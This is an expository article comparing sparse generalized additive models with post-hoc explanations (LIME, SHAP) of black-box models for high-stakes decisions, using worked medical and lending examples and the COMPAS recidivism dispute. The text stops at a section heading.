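# Sparse generalized additive models versus explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions

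## What is a sparse generalized additive model?

A generalized additive model (GAM) is a statistical model that predicts an outcome by adding up a contribution from each input. The inputs might be a patient's age and blood pressure, or a loan applicant's income and debts. Each input has a shape function, a curve or series of steps that shows how much each possible value adds to the total. A GAM is sparse when it uses few inputs or when its shape functions have few steps, and a very sparse one can fit on an index card.

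Much of the interest in these models comes from a dispute over how to make predictions in fields such as medicine and lending, where they influence decisions about individual people. Many predictive models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they turn inputs into a prediction. One response is to keep the black box and use a second method to explain its outputs. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue instead for models that people can read directly, and warn that explaining a black box can make matters worse by giving a false account of it. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, recommend readable models where the underlying relationship is fairly simple, but accept explanation afterwards where only a complex model predicts well enough. Sparse GAMs are one of the main readable options, at least for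 tabular data, which come in rows and named columns like patient records and loan files.

### From a risk to a score

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the chance that a newly admitted patient will die during the stay. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but a model that adds up contributions can produce a sum above 1 or below 0. Statisticians avoid this problem by adding on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), where p is its probability, so a risk of 80% means odds of 4 (four to one). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds and can take any value. A risk of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, a risk of 12% to about −2, and a risk of 88% to about +2. A log-odds score of s converts back to a probability of e^s/(1 + e^s).

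Logistic regression, the standard model for yes/no outcomes, adds straight-line terms on this scale:

log(p/(1−p)) = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + …

Here x1 and x2 are inputs, β0 is a constant, and each of the other βs is the amount that one extra unit of its input adds to the score. This model is limited because each input's contribution must follow a straight line. If a year of age adds 0.03 to the score between 30 and 31, it must also add 0.03 between 80 and 81. A straight line can't represent the risk from body temperature, because very low and very high values are both dangerous.

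Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each straight-line term with a function that takes its shape from the data. The general formula is

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ f_j(x_j)

E[y] is the expected value of the outcome y. When y is 1 for death and 0 for survival, E[y] is the probability of death. The f_j are the shape functions, one for each input x_j. The link function g sets the scale on which their contributions add up. For a yes/no outcome, that scale is usually the log-odds. *Generalized Sparse Additive Models* (Haris, Simon and Shojaie, 2019) gives the expected value itself as the scale for a continuous outcome and its logarithm for a count. Since each f_j depends only on its own input, a reader can study one at a time while holding the other inputs fixed.

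Hastie and Tibshirani's second reason for preferring log-odds was that a population's overall risk affects only the constant on that scale. This suits medical problems where doctors already know the general risk and want to find out what raises or lowers it.

Their examples show how the extra freedom helps. One dataset covered 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970, and the task was to predict five-year survival from age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes. Straight lines accounted for 7% of the deviance, a measure of misfit. Shape functions accounted for 13%, using about four more parameters. Both figures are low, and most of what decided survival lay outside the three inputs. In another dataset, on heart transplants, the fitted curve for age stayed roughly flat until 45 and then climbed sharply. A quadratic curve fitted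 to the same data dipped before it rose. Hastie and Tibshirani suspected that the dip was misleading, though they conceded they had too few patients to tell the two fits apart.

A curve is harder to read than a straight line. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) describes the trade-off in a way most of the field would accept: a straight line is fully transparent and always moves in one direction, but it cannot follow a relationship that bends.

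### Turning a curve into a staircase

In many sparse GAMs, the shape functions are step functions built from threshold features, which are yes/no variables recording whether an input is at or above a given value, such as "age 65 or over". In *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) replace each continuous input with one threshold feature for every value that occurs in the data. Their training program, FastSparse, then gives most of these features a coefficient of zero. Each feature with a nonzero coefficient adds a step to the input's shape function.

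Here is an invented model for the hospital's problem. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly.

| Term | Adds to the score |
| --- | --- |
| Constant (every patient) | −2.0 |
| Age 65 or over | +0.8 |
| Creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or over | +0.6 |
| Breathing rate 20 a minute or over | +0.4 |
| Breathing rate 30 a minute or over | a further +0.5 |

The two breathing terms together make one shape function:

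f(x) = 0.4 × [x ≥ 20] + 0.5 × [x ≥ 30]

where a bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The staircase is at 0 below 20 breaths a minute, at 0.4 from 20 to 29, and at 0.9 from 30 upwards.

A 70-year-old with creatinine of 1.8 and a breathing rate of 32 meets all four conditions, so the score is −2.0 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.3. Since e^0.3 is about 1.35, the risk is 1.35/2.35, or 57%. A fall in breathing rate from 32 to 31 would not change the score. A fall to 25 would remove the 0.5 but not the 0.4, lowering the score to −0.2 and the risk to 45%.

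A 40-year-old with healthy kidneys who is also breathing 32 times a minute has a score of −1.1 and a risk of 25%. Slowing to 25 breaths lowers the score by the same 0.5, but the risk falls to 17%, a drop of 8 percentage points compared with 12 for the older patient. The contributions are constant in log-odds but not in probability, so the same change on a GAM's plot can mean different changes in risk for different patients. The arithmetic also describes only how the model's prediction changes, not how a treatment would affect the patient. A heavy dose of sedative would lower the score by slowing the patient's breathing, but it might kill the patient.

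A plain GAM adds the same amount for fast breathing whether the patient is 40 or 70, so it misses any interaction between breathing rate and age. Modellers can capture such an interaction by adding a pairwise term, which is a function of two inputs. Explainable boosting machines, a widely used family of GAMs, usually include some pairwise terms.

Staircases are biologically unrealistic. The invented model gives breathing rates of 20 and 29 the same score, yet it separates 29 from 30 by half a unit of log-odds. But smooth curves can blur real jumps. Rudin and colleagues cite earlier work that found a jump in mortality around retirement age, which a smoothness penalty might well have removed. *FlagGAM* (2026), a recent method that also builds additive models from a small number of rules, deliberately gives up some flexibility so that each term can be read compactly as a threshold or a category.

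The staircase form makes it easy to add restrictions. If all the coefficients for "at or above" features are zero or positive, the staircase never goes down, as a doctor would expect for creatinine, for example. If there are also only a few coefficients, all small whole numbers, the GAM becomes a scoring system that a nurse can add up at the bedside. A scoring system with a table for converting totals to probabilities is a risk score.

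### Few inputs or few steps

"Sparse" can mean that a model has few inputs or that it has few steps per input. The hospital model, with three inputs and four steps, is sparse in both senses. A model with one input and a staircase of 60 steps is sparse only in the first sense, while a model with 60 inputs and one step for each is sparse only in the second and still gives a reader 60 staircases to examine. During training, FastSparse adds a fixed penalty for every threshold feature it keeps, so four steps on one input add the same penalty as one step on each of four inputs. FastSparse therefore drops an input from the model only when it has removed all of that input's steps.

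On a credit dataset from the American scoring company FICO, Liu and colleagues started with 1,917 threshold features and ended with a model that used only 19.

Using few inputs helps because the reader has fewer graphs to take in. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) asked 305 people recruited online to study and memorize graphs of a house-price model with 4, 8 or 12 inputs. Reading time rose with the number of graphs. The study is much less informative about complexity within a graph, because the number of bends rose almost in step with the number of graphs and the analysis could hardly separate their effects.

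In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 participants, all of whom had passed a graph-reading test, to rate the mental effort of reading individual shape plots on a nine-point scale. Across 144 plots, the number of kinks, defined as local highs or lows where the curve changes direction, explained 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings. Their fitted formula predicts an effort of about 1.7 for a plot with no kinks, 4.4 for one with six and 7.1 for one with fifty. A staircase that only climbs has no kinks, however many steps it has, so the finding favors shape functions that only rise or only fall and is only indirect evidence for short staircases.

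The better argument for few steps is that a specialist can check each one. An intensive-care doctor can look at the step at 30 breaths a minute and say whether it makes sense. Nobody will do that for several hundred steps, many of which may be noise.

Murdoch and colleagues also warn that people should not read much into which terms a model includes if a small change in the data would lead the training method to pick a different set. This applies to sparsity of either kind. A short model is easy to misread this way because it looks like a list of what matters, but if two inputs carry nearly the same information, a sparse model may keep one and drop the other more or less by chance.

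### Where the models come from

The original GAMs of 1986 had no built-in way to leave out inputs, and they behaved well only when inputs were few relative to the number of cases. Ravikumar, Lafferty and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse Additive Models*, added a penalty that removes whole functions. For each input, their algorithm fits a smooth curve to whatever the other functions leave unexplained, shrinks that curve towards zero, and drops the input if the curve was small to begin with. They tried it on artificial data with 150 cases and 200 inputs, only four of which mattered. *Generalized Additive Model Selection* (Chouldechova and Hastie, 2015) introduced GAMSEL, which uses the data to choose between no effect, a straight line and a simple curve for each input. In 2019 Haris and colleagues showed that most of the sparse methods proposed until then were versions of one convex optimization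 problem, with penalties related to the lasso. The lasso, or ℓ1 penalty, penalizes each coefficient in proportion to its size. That keeps the problem easy to solve, but a penalty heavy enough to remove most of the terms also shrinks the ones that remain, so the 0.8 for age in the hospital model might become 0.5. Liu and colleagues belong to a later group who use an ℓ0 penalty, which adds the same amount for every nonzero coefficient, whatever its size, and so doesn't shrink the ones that remain. Finding the exact best model under an ℓ0 penalty is NP-hard (no known method does it quickly in every case), so FastSparse uses local search to find a good solution instead.

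### Judging a risk model

Rudin and colleagues name two measures for models that output a risk, AUC and calibration. They test different things.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two patients died, with scores of 0.3 and −1.0, and three survived, with scores of −0.6, −1.2 and −2.0. There are six pairs of one death and one survival. The model ranks five correctly, but it scores the patient who died at −1.0 below the survivor at −0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

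Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 57% risk of death, about 57 in 100 of them die. A model can have good calibration and a poor AUC, or the reverse. If someone changed the constant in the hospital model from −2.0 to −1.0, every score would go up by 1, so the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. But the 70-year-old's predicted risk would rise from 57% to 79%. This wouldn't matter to a doctor deciding whom to see first, but it would mislead one telling a family what to expect.

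AUC also depends on which cases the test includes. Rudin and colleagues describe an in vitro fertilization example in which the developers' sample included many obvious cases, which inflated the reported AUC.

### Black boxes, explanations and high stakes

Rudin and colleagues call a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand, or if it is proprietary, so that outsiders cannot see how it works. A large neural network is a black box because it is too complicated. Even the simple four-step hospital model would be a black box to every doctor who used it if a company sold it and kept its coefficients secret.

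A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, produced by a separate method that leaves the model unchanged. For example, it might list the inputs that counted most for one patient. A sparse GAM is interpretable by design, which means that constraints during training make the model itself readable.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, which Murdoch and colleagues call descriptive accuracy. If an explanation names age as the main reason for a patient's high risk, but the black box would have given the same risk at any age, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible to a doctor. This problem hardly arises with a GAM, because the constant and the shape functions are the whole calculation and also serve as the explanation. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish descriptive accuracy from predictive accuracy, which is how well the model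 fits the world, and an explanation can be faithful to a model that fits the world badly.

How much interpretability matters depends on the decision. A decision is high-stakes when an error can seriously harm someone's health, freedom or livelihood and nobody is likely to catch it in time. Deciding which patients go to intensive care is high-stakes. So is refusing someone a mortgage, if neither the applicant nor the loan officer can tell that the score was based on a mistyped income. Rudin and colleagues think interpretability is probably unnecessary for advertising, where a mistake does little harm, and even for medical software that outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan, because a person can check and correct the outline.

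## Why use a readable model instead of explaining an opaque one?

The best-known case against explained black boxes is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives five reasons for using readable models in high-stakes decisions instead.

The first reason is that the black box is often no more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that a more complicated model must be more accurate, at least for structured data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of missed payments. Once someone has prepared such data carefully, logistic regression and short lists of rules often predict about as well as neural networks. Rudin draws partly on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data,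 the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But because the team could interpret its results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. One project can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that comparing models on a fixed dataset can undervalue readability.

The second reason is that if a black box really is too complicated to read, any readable explanation of it must be wrong for some inputs. If the explanation agreed with the black box on every possible input, people could use the explanation instead. Rudin adds that if the explanation is wrong for one case in ten, people can't trust it, and so they can't trust the black box either.

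An explanation can also be correct and still leave out important information. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a neural network's output. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it shows a transverse flute. The maps look almost the same, and neither shows how the network used the highlighted parts.

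A readable model also helps people account for facts that aren't in the database. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. According to Rudin, the score doesn't include how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. They can't do this sensibly without knowing what the score includes and how much each item counts. With the invented hospital model, a doctor who knows that a patient has just had a stroke can weigh that against the 0.8 for being 65 or over. The doctor can also see that kidney disease needs little further adjustment, because the creatinine term already reflects it.

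### Mistakes in the inputs

Rudin's last reason is that complicated models make human error more likely. By Rudin's count, COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If a clerk gets each entry wrong 1% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance that 130 entries are all right is 0.99^130, or about 0.27. About 73% of forms would then contain at least one mistake, and about 37% would contain two or more. These figures don't support the suggestion by Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, that a 1% error rate could put multiple wrong entries on almost every form.

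The company behind COMPAS, Northpointe, which trades as equivant, also disputes the count. In equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company states that most of the 137 items on its questionnaire assess a defendant's needs, and that the risk score has only six inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, concede that the score for violent crime uses at most 26 of the 137. The count makes a large difference:

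| Entries | Where the count comes from | Forms with a mistake, at 1% per entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 130 | Rudin | 73% |
| 26 | Rudin and colleagues, upper limit for the violent score | 23% |
| 6 | equivant | 6% |
| 3 | A rule list using age, sex and prior offenses | 3% |

Six may be too low, because some COMPAS inputs are subscales that combine several answers. But the 73% figure applies to the whole questionnaire, not the risk score.

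Using fewer inputs means fewer mistakes, but a mistake in any remaining input tends to matter more. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which the scoring system was simple and public, but someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history. The court released the defendant, who killed a bystander before the trial. The better argument for a readable model is that someone has a chance of catching the error. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on their article, describes a Mr. Rodríguez, whom a parole board turned down because of an error. With a published formula, a prisoner or a lawyer can recalculate the score.

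### COMPAS against three rules

Rudin compares COMPAS with a model from CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules. The model predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses.
- The person has more than three prior offenses.

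If none of its rules apply, the CORELS list predicts no arrest. CORELS minimizes the share of training cases that the list gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. FastSparse's ℓ0 penalty works in much the same way, but FastSparse builds a GAM instead of a list.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that a linear model with just two features was nearly equivalent to COMPAS. In response, equivant said that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested their model on the same data, which would inflate its measured accuracy, and that the similar performance in any case confirmed that COMPAS predicts well.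 But matching a two-feature model is a weak reason to use a product that costs money and that defendants can't inspect.

Rudin and colleagues don't recommend using the three rules, however, and say that no such decision should depend only on age and criminal history. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns that datasets like this one can contain many measurement biases and errors. Noisy outcomes also limit how well any model can do, which makes ties more likely. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys and criminological theory, not with machine learning, so a tie with it can't by itself show that simple rules match the best black boxes. Rudin relies for that claim on other studies of recidivism, in which standard machine learning methods did about as well as readable ones.

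### What ProPublica's model showed about race

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Part of its evidence was a regression that predicted COMPAS scores from race, age, sex and criminal history. Race had a large coefficient, and ProPublica concluded that being black led to a higher score even after controlling for the other variables. Rudin treats this regression as an unfaithful explanation of COMPAS, because a model that imitates COMPAS may use race where COMPAS uses something correlated with race.

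To work out how COMPAS uses age, Rudin and colleagues looked at people with no known criminal history before the current arrest. Under the published formula, these people should have the lowest possible score for their age, so their scores should show what age contributes by itself. The formula makes that contribution linear, but in the data the raw score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.033 a year from there to about 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

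ProPublica sorted people into three broad age groups, which fit badly among the young, where the age curve is steepest. Because race is correlated with age in these data, a race term can capture age effects that these groups miss. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve and tried to predict the remainder, adding race hardly helped. With boosted trees, for example, it reduced the typical error from 0.521 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

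This reconstruction has weaknesses. The researchers assumed that COMPAS adds up a separate contribution from each input, and they had none of the answers about work, education or drug use. They admit that only the designers of COMPAS could verify the reconstruction. The company came close to conceding the bend when it replied, as quoted by Rudin and colleagues, that the published formula was informal and that its guide was no place to discuss transformations of variables.

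Others criticized ProPublica on different grounds. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, attributed its findings to faulty statistics, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* maintains that the scores are equally accurate for black and white defendants. Much of that dispute is about which measure of fairness to use, which modeling age more accurately can't resolve.

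The COMPAS episode is better evidence against secrecy than against post-hoc explanation. ProPublica couldn't run invented defendants through COMPAS to see how the score changed, whereas a bank can test its own model this way. COMPAS also doesn't seem to be complicated. Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it, and the reconstruction treats it as a nonlinear additive model, which would make it a GAM.

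### Must an explanation be wrong?

The age curve also shows a gap in Rudin's logical argument. If the curve is right, it correctly explains one part of COMPAS, even though nobody could use it to replace the whole model. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed a decision, can also be correct without replacing the model. "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt" is either true or false of the lender's model, and the lender can check by running the model again. Rudin instead objects to counterfactuals because several changes might each reverse a refusal, and the lender doesn't know whether the applicant would find it easier to pay off debt or to get a better-paid job. That makes the explanation less useful, but not wrong. Rudin's argument does establish that no readable summary can match an irreducibly complicated model everywhere.

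Rudin's worry about the one case in ten is also overstated. Whoever owns the black box can run it alongside the explanation model on any applicant and see whether the two agree. Her argument is stronger on whether they agree for the same reason, which is much harder to check. A recidivism model might use age and criminal history, while an explanation that matches its predictions attributes a predicted arrest to the person being black. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) calls this kind of account a "how-possibly" explanation, because it gives one way that the black box might work.

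In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, the philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) grants that explanation models compute something different from the black box and sometimes disagree with it. But he denies that they therefore give little understanding, because people can learn from an inaccurate account. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, ignores the attraction between gas molecules, but students still learn from it how pressure, volume and temperature are related, and that the attraction hardly matters in ordinary conditions.

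Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method that makes many altered copies of one case, runs them all through the black box and fits a simple linear model to the results. Like the gas law, LIME simplifies, and it sets the effect of unimportant features to zero. It once showed that a classifier for telling wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the background. A developer doesn't need a perfectly faithful explanation to see that such a classifier is useless. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, similarly answers Rudin that science has not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth. One neural network for chest x-rays picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine, and Rudin concedes that even an explained black box would have revealed this.

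But the comparison with physics has limits. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails and have a more accurate equation to use instead, while a loan applicant looking at a LIME chart has no such knowledge or alternative. The lender also chose to use a black box, whereas physicists can't choose how gases behave. More importantly, Fleisher concedes that there is strong reason to use a readable model where it is comparably accurate, and that someone refused a loan should hear the actual reason for the decision. His defense therefore mostly covers tasks where a readable model would predict worse.

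*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports evidence from tabular data that leans against Rudin's position but does not settle the question. A black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for a GAM with smooth curves, which means it correctly ranked about 17 more of every thousand pairs of one positive and one negative case. A predictor built from explanations of the black box was nearly as accurate as the black box itself.

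This does not prove that the explanations gave the right reasons in individual cases, because a predictor can score well on average and still get many people's reasons wrong.

Rudin could also argue that there is little reason to keep the black box if a predictor built from its explanations performs nearly as well. However, a predictor that combines thousands of local explanations may be no easier to read.

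The same project illustrates another of Rudin's worries, that an explained black box leaves people with two models to troubleshoot. Reading LIME's output in the obvious way reversed every explanation. The researchers caught the mistake during development and wrote a test for it, but a hospital or bank might miss it. Even a correct explanation can mislead the people it is for. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that explanations often don't mean what they seem to mean, and that interpreting them takes detailed expert knowledge. Patients and loan applicants seldom have that knowledge.

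### Validated accuracy in medicine

A critic can accept these complaints about explanations and still reject Rudin's remedy. Some writers on medical ethics think doctors should care more about whether a system works, which trials can establish, than about how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on convincing theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, and it took clinical trials to show they were wrong. On this view, insisting on a readable model is dangerous whenever it is less accurate, because some patients will go undiagnosed. Regulators should instead approve each system for a specific task, after trials against standard care, and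 keep checking it in use.

*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this kind of position reliabilism and treats it as a rival to both post-hoc explanation and interpretability by design. *To explain or not to explain*, on clinical decision tools, cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognize. It also warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause, which they can also do when reading a GAM's shape function.

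Rudin's most direct reply is that the objection assumes a readable model is less accurate, so it doesn't apply when the model is just as accurate. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can drop substantially when a hospital buys new x-ray equipment. A trial also measures performance over many patients, so it can't reveal that someone mistyped a particular patient's creatinine. Other ethicists add that a prediction helps only if the doctor interprets it properly and the patient accepts it, so a slightly less accurate model that people understand might lead to better health. That is plausible, but the claim needs testing in trials just as a black box does.

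### What counts as interpretable?

Fleisher notes that the computer scientist Zachary Lipton and others have questioned whether the word "interpretable" has any agreed meaning. One strict test is whether a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The hospital model passes easily. A GAM with 60 inputs and many steps per input might not, and a linear model with thousands of terms certainly wouldn't, so a model from a simple family isn't necessarily interpretable by this test.

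Rudin says interpretability can't have a single definition, because what helps a judge may not help a radiologist. Fleisher says a model is interpretable for someone who can understand it well enough. Both views are sensible, but their flexibility makes it harder to test Rudin's claim that no high-stakes application has yet turned up that needs a complete black box. For images, Rudin's readable alternative is a neural network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples, and nobody can follow most of its calculations. If the definition is broad enough to include that network, the claim rules out less. The claim is easier to test for tabular data, where a reader can count the inputs and steps.

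### Secrecy and cost

Organizations keep paying for opaque models, even if simple ones do as well as Rudin says, partly because opaque models are more profitable to sell. A company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell three rules that a judge can memorize. Rudin points out that a secret model with very few terms is also easy to reverse-engineer, which gives its owner a reason to make it complicated. Meanwhile, the company doesn't suffer the consequences of a bad prediction. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter's proprietary model. The model rated the air as good when other models showed that it was dangerous, and outsiders couldn't find out why.

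The usual defense of trade secrets is that companies won't invest in research without them. Rudin and colleagues accept that this defense was reasonable for COMPAS, which took years of work, but argue that academics will now build such models for free. Rudin sees policy as the only way around the profit motive.

Another defense of black boxes is that people will game a model they can see. Rudin replies that a good score should reward real improvement, so that people who try to raise their credit score become better borrowers. This works for inputs such as unpaid debt, which applicants can improve only by becoming safer risks, but not for the many inputs in predictive models that only correlate with repayment. Age and past convictions are hard to fake, so gaming is less of a concern in the courts than in lending.

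Readable models also take more work to build. Someone has to decide what readable means for the task and construct meaningful inputs, and the computer has to solve a harder optimization problem. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months adding and dropping variables and rounding points by hand to try to make a scoring system before an algorithm helped. Many organizations have no analysts trained to do this. Garouani and Mothe (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, complain that researchers still focus on explaining black boxes instead of designing readable models.

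Rudin argues that when a decision is high-stakes, avoiding a flawed model is worth the analysts' time. The tradeoff can differ in other fields. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* notes that building a readable model as accurate as a black box takes considerable subject expertise, and raises the possibility that astronomers might sometimes settle for the black box, since their mistakes do far less social harm than mistakes in a hospital or a court.

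## How faithful are post-hoc explanations?

Anyone who keeps a black box to avoid the work of building a readable model has to rely on explanations of it. Two of the most widely used methods for tabular data, LIME and SHAP, explain one prediction at a time by giving each input a number, called an attribution. Their charts look similar, but their attributions measure different things. Neither method directly shows a refused loan applicant what to change, which is what the applicant is most likely to ask.

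### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME is "model-agnostic" because it works on any model that can be run, without access to its internals. It runs the black box on altered copies of a case and fits a simple model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that more closely resemble the original. The simple model's coefficients are the attributions.

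In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, z is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

LIME's explanation can depend heavily on how far the copies may stray from the original, which someone has to choose. In the invented hospital model, breathing adds 0.4 to the score from 20 to 29 breaths a minute and 0.9 from 30 upwards. Suppose LIME fits a straight line to this term for a patient at 32 breaths, with one equally weighted copy at each whole number. If the copies run from 31 to 33, the slope is zero. If they run from 27 to 37, it is about 0.05 per breath, and if they run from 12 to 52, about 0.03. Each line is the best fit to its own copies, but none shows that the score drops by 0.5 between 30 and 29, which is visible on the shape function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026)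 treats the choice of neighborhood as a modeling assumption. Because the copies are random, two runs of LIME on the same patient can also differ. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) lists this instability among LIME's drawbacks.

### How SHAP works

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output over a background dataset, such as past patients, and divides that difference among the inputs. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

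For any set S of inputs, let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in S keep this case's values and the background data supply the rest. With d inputs in all, the SHAP value of input i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The last bracket is the change in the average output when input i is added to S. The factorials weight these changes so that φ_i is their average over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

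Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approve) if an applicant has both a job and collateral, and 0 otherwise. In the background data, half the people have a job, half have collateral, and the two are independent, so the average output is 0.25.

For an applicant who has both a job and collateral, fixing the job alone raises the average output from 0.25 to 0.5, and fixing the collateral as well raises it to 1. The job therefore adds 0.25 if it is fixed first and 0.5 if it is fixed second, which averages to 0.375. The collateral's contribution is also 0.375, and 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1, the model's output.

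For an applicant with a job but no collateral, the job again adds 0.25 if it joins first. It adds nothing if it joins second, because the model refuses everyone without collateral, so its SHAP value is 0.125. The lack of collateral lowers the average from 0.25 to 0 if it joins first and from 0.5 to 0 if it joins second, so its SHAP value is −0.375.

| Applicant | Output | SHAP value, job | SHAP value, collateral | Effect of switching job status | Effect of switching collateral status |
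| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job and collateral | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | −1 | −1 |
| Job only | 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0 | +1 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0 | 0 |

Having a job is worth 0.375 to one applicant and 0.125 to another because its value depends on whether the applicant also has collateral. The values also don't show how changing a feature would affect the output. The applicant with only a job has a positive value for it, but losing the job would not change the output. The applicant with neither a job nor collateral has a negative value for each, but gaining only one would not change the output either.

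*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) shows where these numbers come from. Any model can be written as a GAM that allows interactions among any number of inputs, and SHAP divides each interaction evenly among the inputs involved. In the lending example, having a job contributes 0.25 by itself. The interaction adds 0.25 when the applicant has both and subtracts 0.25 when the applicant has only the job. Half of the interaction goes to the job, so its SHAP value is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 in the first case and 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125 in the second. An input can even have a SHAP value of zero because its interactions cancel out.

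A purely additive model has no interactions for SHAP to divide among the inputs. If SHAP fills in the missing inputs independently of the fixed ones, each value is the shape function minus its average over the background. In the hospital model, being 65 or over adds 0.8. If 40% of the background patients are that old, the average contribution is 0.32, so every patient of 65 or over gets 0.48 for age and every younger patient gets −0.32, whatever their creatinine or breathing rate. The gap between the two groups is still 0.8. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with KernelSHAP, a common approximation that avoids evaluating every possible set of inputs. On a GAM without interactions, its values fell almost exactly on the shape function.

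The result implies that SHAP is most faithful for models that people can already understand without it. The result holds only on the scale where the model is additive. If a hospital applied SHAP to the predicted probability instead of the log-odds, the conversion would create interactions, and the SHAP value for age would again depend on the other inputs.

### Choosing the background

A SHAP value compares the case with a background, so a different background can change the value. If the lender used only applicants with collateral as the background, the applicant with both a job and collateral would get 0.5 for the job and 0 for the collateral, even though the model would refuse that person without collateral.

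When inputs are correlated, SHAP values also depend on how SHAP fills in the missing ones. Interventional SHAP draws them from the background data without regard to the fixed inputs, while observational SHAP draws them only from people who match on the fixed inputs. Suppose a model approves everyone with a job and ignores collateral, but half the people in the data have both and the rest have neither. For an applicant with both, interventional SHAP gives 0.5 to the job and nothing to the collateral. Observational SHAP gives 0.25 to each, because anyone with collateral also has a job, and anyone without it does not. Observational SHAP could likewise give race a value in a recidivism model that uses only age and criminal history, much like the race coefficient in ProPublica's regression.

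That makes interventional SHAP the safer choice for learning what a model uses, and Bordt and von Luxburg prove that it recovers a GAM's shape functions even when the inputs are correlated. But it runs the model on applicants who don't exist, such as jobless people with collateral in this example, and a black box may give odd predictions for them. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or the data.

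### When methods disagree

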